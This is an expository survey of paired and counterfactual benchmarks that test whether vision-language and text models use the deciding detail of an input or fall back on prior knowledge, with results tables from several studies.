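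The order of the pictures can also reveal the answer. If the original is always picture A, a model can answer "Which bird has more than two wings?" with "B" every time, even if the labels are neutral. Putting the original first in half of the pairs lowers this strategy's accuracy to 50%. It is better to ask about each pair in both orders and require both answers to be correct. The gold answer then changes from B to A while the text stays the same, so the argument for the separate format applies here too. Always giving the same answer scores zero, and guessing at random scores at most 1/4.

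A model that picks the odd-looking picture can still pass when the order changes. If the image generator left a blurred patch near the third wing, the patch moves with the edited picture. The model can choose that picture in both orders without counting wings or even reading which detail the question is about. Because this model sees the pictures, none of the above limits on blind models apply to it.

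The shortcut can also work in the separate format, though it takes more steps. A model could recognize the blur as a sign of editing, assume that editors usually add one part, and answer "three". With both pictures in view, it can compare them directly and doesn't need to know what an edit looks like. One control is a placebo edit, a change that should not change the answer, such as having the generator repaint a patch of sky in the original. If the model chooses by blur, the placebo should mislead it. Yang and colleagues instead cover the deciding objects with gray rectangles in one run and an equal area elsewhere in another. A model that relies on the deciding objects should do much worse only in the first run.

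### When edits remove a telltale feature

Beyond single pairs, editing can also change what a model could learn from a whole dataset. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) analyze this for text in *Competency Problems*. They call a task a competency problem if no single simple feature, such as the presence of one word, gives any information about the correct label. In movie reviews labelled positive or negative, "amazing" should occur equally often with both labels, because a competent reader knows that the word can be negated or used sarcastically.

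Real datasets rarely meet this condition. Gardner and colleagues model the people who create them as follows. Someone draws an example from a balanced source. If it contains "amazing" and is negative, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. Among the accepted examples with "amazing", the share of positive ones is

P(positive | "amazing") = 1 ÷ (2 − r)

The share is 1/2 with no rejection and 2/3 with r = 1/2. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not change the share.

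Now suppose editors take random examples from this dataset, change each one slightly and label the result again. Two quantities determine whether "amazing" still predicts the label in the edited examples. Both are shares of the edited examples that contain the word:

- s, the edit sensitivity, is the share whose label changed in the edit.
- e is the share that did not contain the word before the edit.

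If the bias is the amount by which the share of positive examples exceeds 1/2, the formula in *Competency Problems* can be rearranged to

bias after editing = bias before editing × (1 − e) × (1 − 2s)

The bias disappears in exactly three cases: there was none to begin with (r = 0), every occurrence of the word is new (e = 1), or the edits change the label half the time (s = 1/2). Gardner and colleagues consider only the last case practical, since e = 1 for every word would mean adding every word wherever it was missing.

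They compared this with edited versions of two existing datasets. In BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about paragraphs, the median edit sensitivity of a word was 0.429. With that value and e = 0, the formula gives a remaining bias of about 14% of the original, and almost no word in the edited questions still had a detectable link to either answer. In the IMDb movie reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many words linked to a label as the originals.

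In paired questions, every edit changes the gold answer. With s = 1 and e = 0, the formula multiplies the bias among the edited examples by −1, so if 2/3 of the original reviews with "amazing" are positive, 1/3 of the edited ones are. When a dataset contains both versions of every review, the two biases cancel, and "amazing" occurs equally often with each label. For features that the edit leaves alone, this follows from the pairing, without the formula. A benchmark that published only its edited versions would lose this protection, since a model could learn to give the opposite of the usual answer.

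The formula also assumes that which features an example contains, which ones the editor changes and whether the label changes are all independent. Gardner and colleagues say that human editors can't realistically achieve this, and they treat the result as a guideline. For example, if editors usually reverse a review by inserting "not", they stop one word from giving away the label but make "not" a new giveaway. Designers should check the finished dataset for new patterns like this.

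Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single words isn't enough. In their example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, but a model can memorize the two-word phrases and then misjudge "not very good". But balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn. Pairs partly avoid this dilemma. Any combination of features that both versions share, however long, is balanced, while the deciding detail still predicts the answer. The objection still applies to the edited part, where a combination of changes can give away the answer.

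Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that whether a word occurs equally often with each label is a separate question from whether it should affect the answer. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change the sentiment of the sentence. "Is" and "isn't" can each occur equally often with both labels, yet replacing one with the other reverses the meaning. Word counts therefore can't identify which features should affect the answer. A designer has to know that from the task, for example that wings matter to the bird question and the background doesn't.

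Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that removing such correlations from training data is undesirable, because people rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out. A model asked who the president of the United States is, with no further context, should name the current one. This objection applies more to balanced training sets than to paired tests, which leave the model's knowledge intact and supply the detail that should override the default.

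## Do models denied the input fail on paired questions?

Designers can check the limits on blind models by running models without the input. These models can answer many described what-if questions correctly, but they solve almost no pairs when each version comes in a separate call.

### When the question only describes the change

*WIQA* (Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2019) is a set of 40,695 what-if questions about 379 paragraphs, each describing a process such as beach erosion. The model is given the original paragraph, and the question states a change. The model has to say whether the change leads to a certain outcome ("correct"), leads to the reverse ("opposite") or has no effect. For the outcome "more erosion by the ocean", the answer is "correct" if the waves are bigger, "opposite" if the wind isn't blowing and "no effect" if there are more wildfires.

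Tandon and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on these questions and tested it on topics not in the training set. They then trained and tested it again without the paragraphs. Accuracy fell from 73.8% to 62.4%, while people who had the paragraphs scored 96.3%. Guessing at random among three answers would score 33.3%, so BERT kept about 72% of its accuracy above chance ((62.4 − 33.3) ÷ (73.8 − 33.3)).

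| Type of question | BERT with the paragraph | BERT without the paragraph | "More leads to more" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to something in the paragraph | 79.7% | 60.3% | 76.3% |
| Change from outside the paragraph | 56.1% | 43.7% | 53.6% |
| Change with no effect | 89.4% | 84.2% | 0.3% |
| All questions | 73.8% | 62.4% | 39.4% |

The last column shows a simple baseline that doesn't read the paragraph either. It looks for words such as "more" and "less" in the question, then answers "correct" if both changes go in the same direction and "opposite" if they don't. On questions about changes to something in the paragraph, this rule did almost as well as BERT did with the paragraph. It fails on the third type because it almost never answers "no effect".

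BERT did best on that third type, even without the paragraph. Tandon and colleagues made these questions by taking a change from one paragraph and asking about its effect on a process in another. The two halves therefore often concern unrelated subjects, such as wildfires and the ocean, and a model can detect this from the question alone.

Tandon and colleagues conclude that BERT already had some knowledge of cause and effect. That is plausible, but BERT also trained on nearly 30,000 questions without their paragraphs, so it could have learned regularities in how the questions were written. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two shortcuts.

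General knowledge would be enough to answer many of the questions. The erosion paragraph explains that wind creates waves, which break off bits of rock. This is true of oceans in general, so even without the paragraph, a model that knows it can answer a question about what happens if the wind stops. Longer chains of cause and effect make this somewhat harder, since BERT's accuracy fell faster with each added step when it didn't have the paragraph. A passage with facts that nobody could guess, such as the rules of an invented machine, would make it harder still.

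Scoring the questions about bigger waves and missing wind together wouldn't solve the problem, because their wording differs and a model that can't see the input can get both right from the wording alone.

The same difficulty arises with pictures. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *What If the TV Was Off?*, added hypothetical conditions to 3,144 questions about photographs to make the C-VQA benchmark. One of its yes/no questions is "Would the cat be asleep if it was woken up?" The answer is "no" for any photograph of a cat. ChatGPT wrote most of the yes/no questions without seeing the photographs. It reversed the original answer and then invented a condition to justify the new one, and such a condition can easily give the answer away.

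Counting questions are harder to answer without the image, but ChatGPT tended to write conditions that removed every object, which makes the answer zero whatever the photograph shows. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote the conditions by hand for questions where the condition affects the count indirectly, such as turning off a TV that shows cats. Even so, the answers 0, 1 and 2 are more common in this group than in the other counting questions, which helps a model guess.

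C-VQA tests whether a model takes the stated change into account. VisProg, a system that answers questions about images by writing short programs, scored 75.4% on the original yes/no questions and 29.5% on the what-if versions, below the 50% expected from random guessing. If every condition reverses the answer, a system that ignores the conditions is right only on the questions it originally got wrong. For VisProg that would be 24.6%, close to its actual score, which suggests that it often answered the original question. A model could avoid this error by reading the condition carefully, without looking at the photograph.

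C-VQA also has 3,000 computer-generated diagrams. One question asks how many dots would remain in a set of circles if 24 were removed, with 3, 7, 9 and 11 as options. A blind model can't work out the original number of dots from general knowledge, so it has to guess.

### The same questions with different pasts

TwinPast uses the separate format, and its results come from models available in late 2026. Yang and colleagues built it after examining two streaming-video benchmarks, OVO-Bench and StreamingBench, which include questions about events no longer on screen. Given only the questions and options, the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B answered 40.8% of 4,276 questions correctly and DeepSeek-Flash answered 49.6%.

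Many of the questions about the past could also be answered without earlier frames. The researchers reviewed 400 of them by hand and found that the three or four most recent frames were enough to answer 32%. Both models did better with four recent frames than with 64 frames from the whole video. On OVO-Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 66.9% with four frames and 51.0% with 64.

In all 350 TwinPast pairs, the four recent frames fall within the ending that both videos share. The table shows how the same two models did on these pairs.

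| Input | Qwen3-VL-8B, single questions | Qwen3-VL-8B, pairs | DeepSeek-Flash, single questions | DeepSeek-Flash, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 42.86% | 0% | 43.62% | 2.10% |
| With four recent frames | 42.00% | 0% | 41.00% | 3.14% |
| With up to 64 frames from the whole video | 60.00% | 34.00% | 66.86% | 42.57% |

The theory predicts the zeros for Qwen3-VL-8B, because the researchers ran it without randomness and gave it identical inputs for both versions. The zeros confirm that nothing else in the procedure distinguished the two versions. DeepSeek-Flash's answers varied slightly between calls even at its least random setting. With four frames, it solved 11 pairs and gave swapped answers on 13, so its successes look like chance. With 64 frames, it solved 149 pairs and gave swapped answers on 12.

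Scoring each question separately would have hidden most of this failure. Without any video, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 300 of 700 questions correctly, one in each of 300 pairs. At most 217 of those correct answers can come from the pairs with two options, where giving the same answer to both questions always gets one right. That leaves at least 83 correct answers in the other 133 pairs, where picking an option at random and giving it for both questions would get about 65 right on average. The text probably still reveals which options are plausible.

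### Hiding only the deciding evidence

Removing the whole video is a limited check because it also removes every accidental difference between the versions. A model might solve pairs by noticing a slightly different background or an abrupt join, and a run without the video would never reveal this. Masking is a more direct test for it.

Yang and colleagues ran their test with gray rectangles on 175 pairs, 35 from each of five types of task. Both videos in a pair had the same rectangles at the same times, so the rectangles themselves couldn't reveal which version the model was shown. The next table gives pair accuracy for five of the 23 configurations they tested.

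| Model | Original videos | Other areas masked | Deciding areas masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.43% | 90.29% | 18.86% |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 82.86% | 81.71% | 12.00% |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 47.43% | 49.14% | 2.86% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.71% | 32.00% | 1.14% |
| OneStreamer | 21.14% | 24.00% | 0% |

Masking other areas changed pair accuracy by at most 3.43 points in any configuration, so the gray rectangles themselves had little effect. Masking the deciding areas removed most of the successes. If the models had relied mainly on differences in backgrounds or joins, they should have kept solving pairs, since most of those differences were still visible.

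The test can't exclude every accidental clue. If an image generator left a flaw on the deciding object itself, the rectangle would hide the flaw along with the object. The 18.86% that Gemini 4 Argon kept may reflect other clues, but it is weak evidence of them because uniform guessing would score 17.8% on the full benchmark.

### What the remaining failures mean

With the complete videos, Gemini 4 Argon solved 91.43% of the 350 pairs and never swapped the two answers. The nine general-purpose models solved between 66.57% and 91.43%. Two people who could replay the videos solved 88.29%, so the pairs are solvable and the best model performs at about the human level.

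Streaming systems, which process a video as it arrives, did much worse. In this test, they received the question only at the end, and the best, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime, solved 49.14%. People who watched each video once and then got the question solved 65.43%, which suggests that the streaming condition is itself harder.

The streaming systems failed mostly by giving the same answer to both videos. For nine of the eleven systems, this accounted for 82 to 89% of the unsolved pairs. When these nine gave different answers, both were right 69 to 86% of the time. The other two almost never gave different answers. One of them, VideoLLM-online, answered 40.86% of single questions correctly but solved only 0.86% of pairs, much like a model given no video.

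A system may repeat its answer because it lost the evidence before the question arrived, so a repeated answer doesn't prove that it relied on its prior. To test this, the researchers removed the shared ending, so the question came right after the deciding events. OneStreamer, which keeps a written record of earlier events, rose from 26.29% to 52.29%. Qwen3-VL-4B, which received and kept one frame per second from the entire video, gained only 2.57 points.

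Adding time lowered scores. When the researchers inserted ten minutes of plain gray texture after the deciding events, MiniCPM-o 4.5 fell from 46.29% to 9.14%, although its input then exceeded the length it was configured for. Qwen3-VL-4B fell only from 43.71% to 41.14%. Forgetting therefore explains part of the low score for some systems.

In other cases the evidence was still available. OneStreamer's record of one video listed a spray bottle going into a box at 2–7 seconds and a hairbrush at 7–10 seconds. When asked which went in first, OneStreamer answered "the hairbrush". Another system, AURA, still had access to the whole sampled history for 29 of the counting pairs but solved only one of them. Pair accuracy shows that a system failed to connect the evidence to the answer, but it doesn't show at which step the failure occurred.

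### An audit of 115 video benchmarks

TwinPast is one benchmark, built by people who wanted to block shortcuts. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, provide a wider comparison. They tested 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, with up to 300 questions from each, by giving models increasing amounts of information:

1. the answer options alone
2. the question and the options
3. other questions from the same benchmark, with their answers
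4. a single frame, or written captions of individual frames
5. the video with its frames shuffled, or a tenth of it

A benchmark "breaks" at the first level where a model comes within five percentage points of the reference score, which is normally the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames. Thirty-five benchmarks broke before the model received any visual input: 17 on the options alone, 13 on the question text and 5 on the answers to other questions. Only 38 got through all five levels without breaking. On the 51 benchmarks with complete tests of the last level, accuracy with shuffled frames was a median of 96% of full-video accuracy.

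Of the benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026, 34% broke before any visual input, compared with 19% of those released through 2024. Song and colleagues suggest that this is partly because designers now use language models to write questions and answers, which can leave patterns in the text.

The audit also lists each benchmark's blind lift, which is accuracy without the video minus chance accuracy, in percentage points. The table compares four benchmarks built from contrasting videos with five others.

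| Benchmark | Design | Chance | Without video | Blind lift | With 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalBench-Video | Paired | 50% | 51% | +0.7 | 81% |
| TimeBlind | Paired | 50% | 49% | −0.8 | 71% |
| Vinoground | Paired | 50% | 46% | −4.0 | 82% |
| VidPair-Halluc | Paired | 41% | 27% | −14.2 | 43% |
| COVER | Hypothetical questions | 25% | 51% | +26.1 | 59% |
| EgoSchema | Ordinary | 20% | 39% | +19.3 | 77% |
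| Video-MME | Ordinary | 25% | 52% | +27.0 | 70% |
| VAU-Bench | Ordinary | 25% | 96% | +71.0 | 94% |
| VNBench | Inserted material | 25% | 26% | +1.0 | 74% |

On the first three paired benchmarks, blind models scored within about four points of chance, which is inside the sampling error for 300 questions. The reference model gained 22 to 36 points when given the videos. COVER, whose questions are hypothetical, has about the same blind lift as Video-MME, which fits the results from WIQA. The audit's second set of blind scores shows the same contrast, with 56.7% on both EgoSchema and Video-MME but 50.0% on Vinoground and 47.5% on TimeBlind.

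The result for VidPair-Halluc is less clear. The audit's summary lists chance as 41%, but the audit also counts three answer options per question, which would make chance 33.3% and the blind lift about −6. Song and colleagues also treat a lift of −10 or lower as a possible sign of problems with the answer format. The large negative lift reported for this benchmark is therefore no evidence that it resists shortcuts especially well.

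The paired benchmarks' results also follow partly from their design. Their answers are balanced, so a model that is denied the input and gives the same answer to both versions of a two-option question scores 50%. The audit scores single questions, so it shows that the balancing worked but doesn't measure how often a model answers both questions in a pair correctly. Older balanced datasets such as VQA v2 and NLVR2 have the same limitation when evaluators score each answer separately.

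It also matters whether the designers change the text or the video. VITATECS, like the benchmark of paired film statements, contrasts a true description of a video with an altered one, and its blind lift is 18.5 points. The paired benchmarks with almost no blind lift keep their balance by changing the video.

Benchmarks can also stop blind answers without pairing. VNBench asks about material that its designers inserted into videos, which general knowledge can't predict, and its blind lift is only one point. But a low lift alone doesn't make a benchmark useful. On HourVideo, which has hour-long videos, the lift is 2.7 points, but the reference model scored 21% with 32 frames, below the blind score of 23%, so this test gave no sign that the model benefited from the video.

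The audit provides less evidence about what models do when they have the video and it contradicts what usually happens. One question from NaturalBench-Video concerns a clip of a butterfly emerging from its chrysalis, played in reverse, and asks what transformation is taking place. All nine open models in the study chose the usual direction, an insect turning into a butterfly. So did Claude Opus 5 when it received a fixed set of frames, but it chose the correct answer when it could use tools to inspect the video. This example shows that a model can receive the evidence and still give the usual answer, but it doesn't show how common such errors are, because Song and colleagues selected it from their hardest items.

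## What do current models do when only the deciding detail changes?

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested 24 models on the 687 image pairs of VisualFLIP, using the separate format. The table sorts the pairs by outcome for ten of the models. The three middle columns are calculated from the study's pair accuracy, collapse rate and single-picture accuracy. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

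| Model | Both correct (pair accuracy) | One correct, same answer twice | One correct, different answers | Neither correct | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7% | 6% | 6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.2% | 6% | 8% | 6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 5% | 6% | 10% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 10% | 8% | 5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 11% | 17% | 14% | 13.1% |
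| GPT-5-mini | 45.3% | 22% | 13% | 19% | 27.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6% | 2% | 24% | 32% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.4% | 16% | 24% | 32% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 23.3% | 36% | 12% | 30% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2% | 26% | 13% | 52% | 53.0% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash solved the most pairs. GPT-4o solved fewer than a quarter. It gave the same answer to both versions in half of the pairs where it got at least one right.

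Kimi K2.6 has the lowest collapse rate of all 24 models, but it solved only 41.6% of the pairs. In about a quarter of all pairs, it got one version right and gave a different, wrong answer to the other. A model can respond to a weight changing from 8 kg to 4 kg and still miscalculate the answer.

Kimi's rate may also be too low. Zhu and colleagues limited each reply to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) and recorded an empty reply if a model reached the limit before answering. An empty reply never counts as a repeated answer, so they warn that the limit lowers the collapse rate of models whose replies often run too long.

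Two choices by Zhu and colleagues probably lowered scores overall. They dropped pairs that models found too easy, so 81.2% is not an estimate for typical questions about pictures. They also told the models to put the answer on the first line without writing out any reasoning, and ran all but GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.3 at a low reasoning setting. Those two used full reasoning, so the comparison between models isn't entirely even. Newer models may also do better. Gemini 4 Argon solved 91% of the video pairs in TwinPast.

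### What a falling collapse rate shows

The collapse rate fell from 50.6% for GPT-4o to 27.6% for GPT-5-mini and 5.8% for GPT-5.5. Newer models change their answers more often when the deciding detail changes. But the rate also falls whenever a model solves more pairs, because solved pairs count in the denominator and cannot be collapses.

Counting only pairs with exactly one correct answer removes this effect. GPT-4o repeated its answer on about 76% of those pairs, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 54% and GPT-5.5 on 45%. The newest models have far fewer such pairs but still repeat their answer on about half of them. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the collapse rate fell from 23.2% to 13.1%, while the share of repeated answers among these pairs stayed at about 40%. The collapse rate fell nearly entirely because the newer model solved more pairs. That is real progress, since a model can't reliably solve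 pairs without using the deciding detail, but it doesn't mean that the remaining errors are of a different kind.

A low collapse rate can also come from unstable answers. To check this, Zhu and colleagues made placebo edits of the same size as the deciding edits. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the deciding edits and 2% of the placebo edits, so its answers followed the deciding detail. GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 81% of the deciding edits but also after 40% of the placebo edits, so some of its changed answers probably had nothing to do with that detail.

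Models seem to repeat some answers because they miss the edit. When Zhu and colleagues made the difference easier to see by changing more of the deciding objects at once, the collapse rate fell for both counts and positions.

### Which changes are hardest

The hardest kind of change depends on the model. The next table gives pair accuracy for the four kinds of edit.

| Model | Count | Visible property | Position | Rule |
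|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84.9% | 90.5% | 70.7% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.6% | 86.4% | 68.0% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.2% | 74.0% | 48.7% | 46.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 20.9% | 40.0% | 20.3% |

The best models do worst on rules, such as the angle of a mirror, and on positions. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4o did worst on counts. Many weaker models failed both versions of the counting pairs, and the collapse rate leaves those pairs out, so a low collapse rate on counting doesn't mean that a model is good at counting.

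Zhu and colleagues conclude that changes to visible properties and positions tend to cause the most collapse. Nine of the ten closed models from 2026 did have their highest collapse rate on position changes. But nine of the ten also had their lowest rate on changes to visible properties, so that part of the conclusion mainly describes older and smaller models. GPT-4o, for example, had a collapse rate of 61.7% on changes to visible properties, compared with 4.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Among the rendered pairs, tasks that involve following a path or checking whether things are connected produced much more collapse than arithmetic.

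Image-inspection tools, such as zoom, added little in this test. Five of the models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to use such tools. They solved 7.1% to 10.6% of the pairs, compared with 9.2% for the original model. Their collapse rates were 42.6% to 53.0%, compared with 53.0% for the original. All five are small, and the instruction to answer on the first line may have discouraged them from using their tools, so the result is weak evidence about what tools could add to a leading model.

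### When the model has already answered

Zhu and colleagues also ran ten of the larger models in the sequential mode, where the edited picture follows the model's first answer in the same conversation. The last column shows how often the second answer repeated the first. This rate and the collapse rate cover different sets of pairs, so they are not directly comparable.

| Model | Pair accuracy, separate calls | Pair accuracy, one conversation | First answer repeated |
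|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 76.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 69.1% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 52.1% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.2% | 49.3% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.3% | 27.7% | 48.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.5% | 27.2% | 36.5% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 59.7% | 21.3% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 31.0% | 13.2% |

Nine of the ten models solved fewer pairs in one conversation than in separate calls, although Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only half a point. Qwen3.6-Plus, which was nearly the best model in separate calls, lost 31 points, and GLM-5V-Turbo lost 38. These models can often read the edited picture correctly on its own, but many of their answers don't change once they have already given one in the same conversation.

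Some of the loss may instead come from a tighter limit on reply length. The sequential test appears to have allowed 1,024 tokens per reply, a quarter of the limit for separate calls, so more replies may have ended before the model reached an answer. A reply cut off before an answer doesn't count as a repeat, so this wouldn't directly explain the repeated answers, but less room for reasoning could also make a model more likely to keep its first answer.

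GPT-4o was the only model that improved. Repeating the question gives the model a clue that something has changed, and the model can also compare the two pictures. The results suggest that GPT-4o sometimes changed its answer without working out the new one. On rule changes, it repeated its first answer only 15.6% of the time, yet its pair accuracy fell from 20.3% to 14.4%. A test where both pictures have the same gold answer would show how often a model changes its answer when it shouldn't.

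### When the edit contradicts the prior

Many edits in VisualFLIP don't contradict what a model already expects, so a low collapse rate there is weak evidence of how the model would handle an edit that does, such as a bird with three wings.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested how models count when an image conflicts with the usual answer. They added a leg to animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a game board, and removed pieces from the starting position in chess. They then asked five leading models of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) to count. In a check on 66 unedited images, all five models answered every question correctly. In the main test, their accuracy averaged 17.05% across seven subjects, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual count.

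Without the optical illusions, one of the seven subjects, the average would be even lower, at 11.4%. The illusion questions are yes/no, so guessing yields 50%, and half of the illusions were unedited. The models were right only 2.12% of the time on animals with an extra leg.

Changing the prompts made little difference. Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised average accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70. Removing the background helped much more, raising accuracy to 38.14% and lowering the share of usual answers to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues take this as evidence that familiar surroundings prompt a model to recall the answer instead of counting.

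They also looked for where in the model the information about the extra leg is lost. A vision-language model first uses a vision encoder to turn the picture into numbers that the language model can use. In one small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output correctly distinguished four-legged mammals from five-legged ones 95.26% of the time. The full model was right 49.71% of the time, about the same as guessing, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. The encoder's output therefore contained information about the extra leg. But the classifier had learned this one distinction from thousands of examples, so its success doesn't show that the language model could easily have used the same information.

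For the reasoning models without image tools, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning to about 40%, then fell as the reasoning got longer still. This is only a correlation, and models may reason longest about the images they find hardest. Giving o4-mini image tools raised its accuracy from 23.18% to 25.08%, but it used the tools on fewer than a third of the questions.

Later models have improved, though unevenly. In retests by Vo and colleagues, Grok 4 scored 17.71% and GPT-5 scored 30.72%. GPT-5 scored 84.72% on chess pieces but only 4.76% on animal legs. Moondream-2B, a far smaller model trained specifically to count, scored 74.36% on the legs, so the legs in the pictures were clear enough to count.

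*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent retest in which Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3% on this benchmark. This figure combines counting and yes/no questions, so it isn't directly comparable with 17.05%. But the five older models averaged 25.11% on the yes/no questions about edited images, so their combined score would still be far below 60%. The benchmark has been public since 2025, so some of the gain may come from training on its images or similar ones.

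Lan and colleagues also made new pairs, such as a laboratory with a microscope and the same laboratory with a toaster in its place. They asked whether each object was visible in each version, and counted a pair as solved only if all four yes/no answers were correct. None of the six models they tested solved more than 10% of these pairs, and the average was 4.2%, below the 6.25% expected from coin tosses. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only candidate questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had answered incorrectly. They also didn't allow models to write out any reasoning. The other five models weren't used to select the questions but also scored poorly, so the difficulty isn't specific to Gemini.

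*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) gives a better estimate for 2026, as it does not describe selecting pairs by model failure. Each of its 554 pairs shows a subject with the usual number of some part and with an unusual number, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the originals and 49.5% on the edited versions, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. A single model with those average scores would have a pair accuracy (both versions right) between 41.1% and 49.5%. In about 77% of the errors on edited versions, the models gave the usual number.

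A high score on the originals didn't predict success on the edited versions. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the originals, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the edited versions. The open model Gemma 4 31B had the highest accuracy on the edited versions, 64.6%. Models had more trouble with missing parts than with extra ones, giving the usual number 64 to 67% of the time after a removal and 22 to 36% after an addition. A test designer who only adds parts could therefore underestimate how often a model follows its prior.

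These results mostly come from models answering without extended reasoning, which Alzahrani and colleagues switched off for the main test. When they switched it on for four open models, accuracy on edited versions rose by an average of only 3.8 points. They did not report results with reasoning on for the study's two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that the models recognized the subject from the picture and then recalled the number. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in PriVE-Bench, where GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on originals and 15.1% on edited versions.

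### Edits to three-dimensional scenes

The same test works for models that receive a room as a point cloud, a set of colored points measured in space. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?*, kept the question and the part of the room the same and changed one object, for example by removing keyboards or moving a lamp from above a table to below it. Some edits change what kind of response is appropriate. If a room has two chairs and the model is asked what color the chair is, it should ask which one or describe both. If one chair is then removed, it should name the color of the other.

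A pair counts as solved only if both responses are appropriate and contain no false claims about the scene. Zhao and colleagues tested two models, SceneCOT and GPT4Scene, after training them on questions from their benchmark with three different methods. The three methods were ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, a standard form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, and their own method HORN, which adds a reward for choosing the right kind of response.

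| Model and training | Original correct | Edited version correct | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SceneCOT, fine-tuning | 62.64% | 59.34% | 41.76% |
| SceneCOT, GRPO | 70.33% | 69.23% | 61.54% |
| SceneCOT, HORN | 75.82% | 75.82% | 70.33% |
| GPT4Scene, fine-tuning | 61.54% | 64.84% | 51.65% |
| GPT4Scene, GRPO | 61.54% | 62.64% | 50.55% |
| GPT4Scene, HORN | 62.64% | 65.93% | 52.75% |

SceneCOT with fine-tuning answered about 60% of the original questions and about 60% of the edited ones correctly, but it got both right in only 42% of the pairs. The HORN version got both right in 70%, which is good evidence that its answers often depend on the scene. On the benchmark's ordinary questions, it scored 77.2% with the scene and still scored 39.29% with the question text alone.

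The results cover only models trained on this benchmark, so they don't show how the released versions would respond to the edits. The sample may also be smaller than stated. Zhao and colleagues report 1,820 pairs, but every percentage in the table equals a whole number of pairs out of 91, which would be very unlikely with 1,820 pairs. With 91 pairs, HORN's lead over GRPO would be eight pairs for SceneCOT and two for GPT4Scene.

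## Does seeing both versions side by side reduce answers from prior knowledge?

A model that gets only the picture of the three-winged bird has to detect the extra wing on its own. In the side-by-side format, it could compare that picture with one of the ordinary bird. PriVE-Bench, which Sun and colleagues published in July 2026, is the most direct test of whether this helps. Most models gave fewer answers from prior knowledge when they had both pictures, but on average about half of their answers still followed prior knowledge.

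The benchmark has 722 originals and 1,469 edited cases. Many originals appear in several cases. For example, 58 pictures of common objects supply 348 of them. The edits fall into five domains:

- object existence, where an object lacks a part it normally has
- counting, where the number of parts or objects is unusual
- fashion, where a logo or monogram has a different layout
- industry, where a common object breaks a convention, such as its usual color
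- medical, which uses the brain scans with a swapped tumor region

Each case comes with a yes/no question, a multiple-choice question and an open question. Sun and colleagues ran eight models in three conditions: the original alone, the edited version alone, and both together with neutral labels. In every condition, the prompt mentioned the usual answer before asking about the picture, to test whether a model reports what it sees even when it has just been reminded what to expect. They turned extended reasoning off or set it to the lowest level the provider allowed.

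### One picture, then two

The table gives each model's average over the five domains. The last two columns show the change, in percentage points, from the edited version alone to both versions together.

| Model | Original alone, correct | Edited alone, correct | Edited alone, prior-following errors | Change in accuracy with both | Change in prior-following errors with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
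| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | +7.8 | −8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | +0.7 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3% | 31.6% | 66.2% | +10.1 | −18.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | +9.5 | −14.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8% | 27.5% | 68.6% | +4.4 | −3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | 59.7% | +4.0 | −4.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9% | 39.7% | 53.9% | −8.0 | +6.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | 61.1% | +11.4 | −9.4 |

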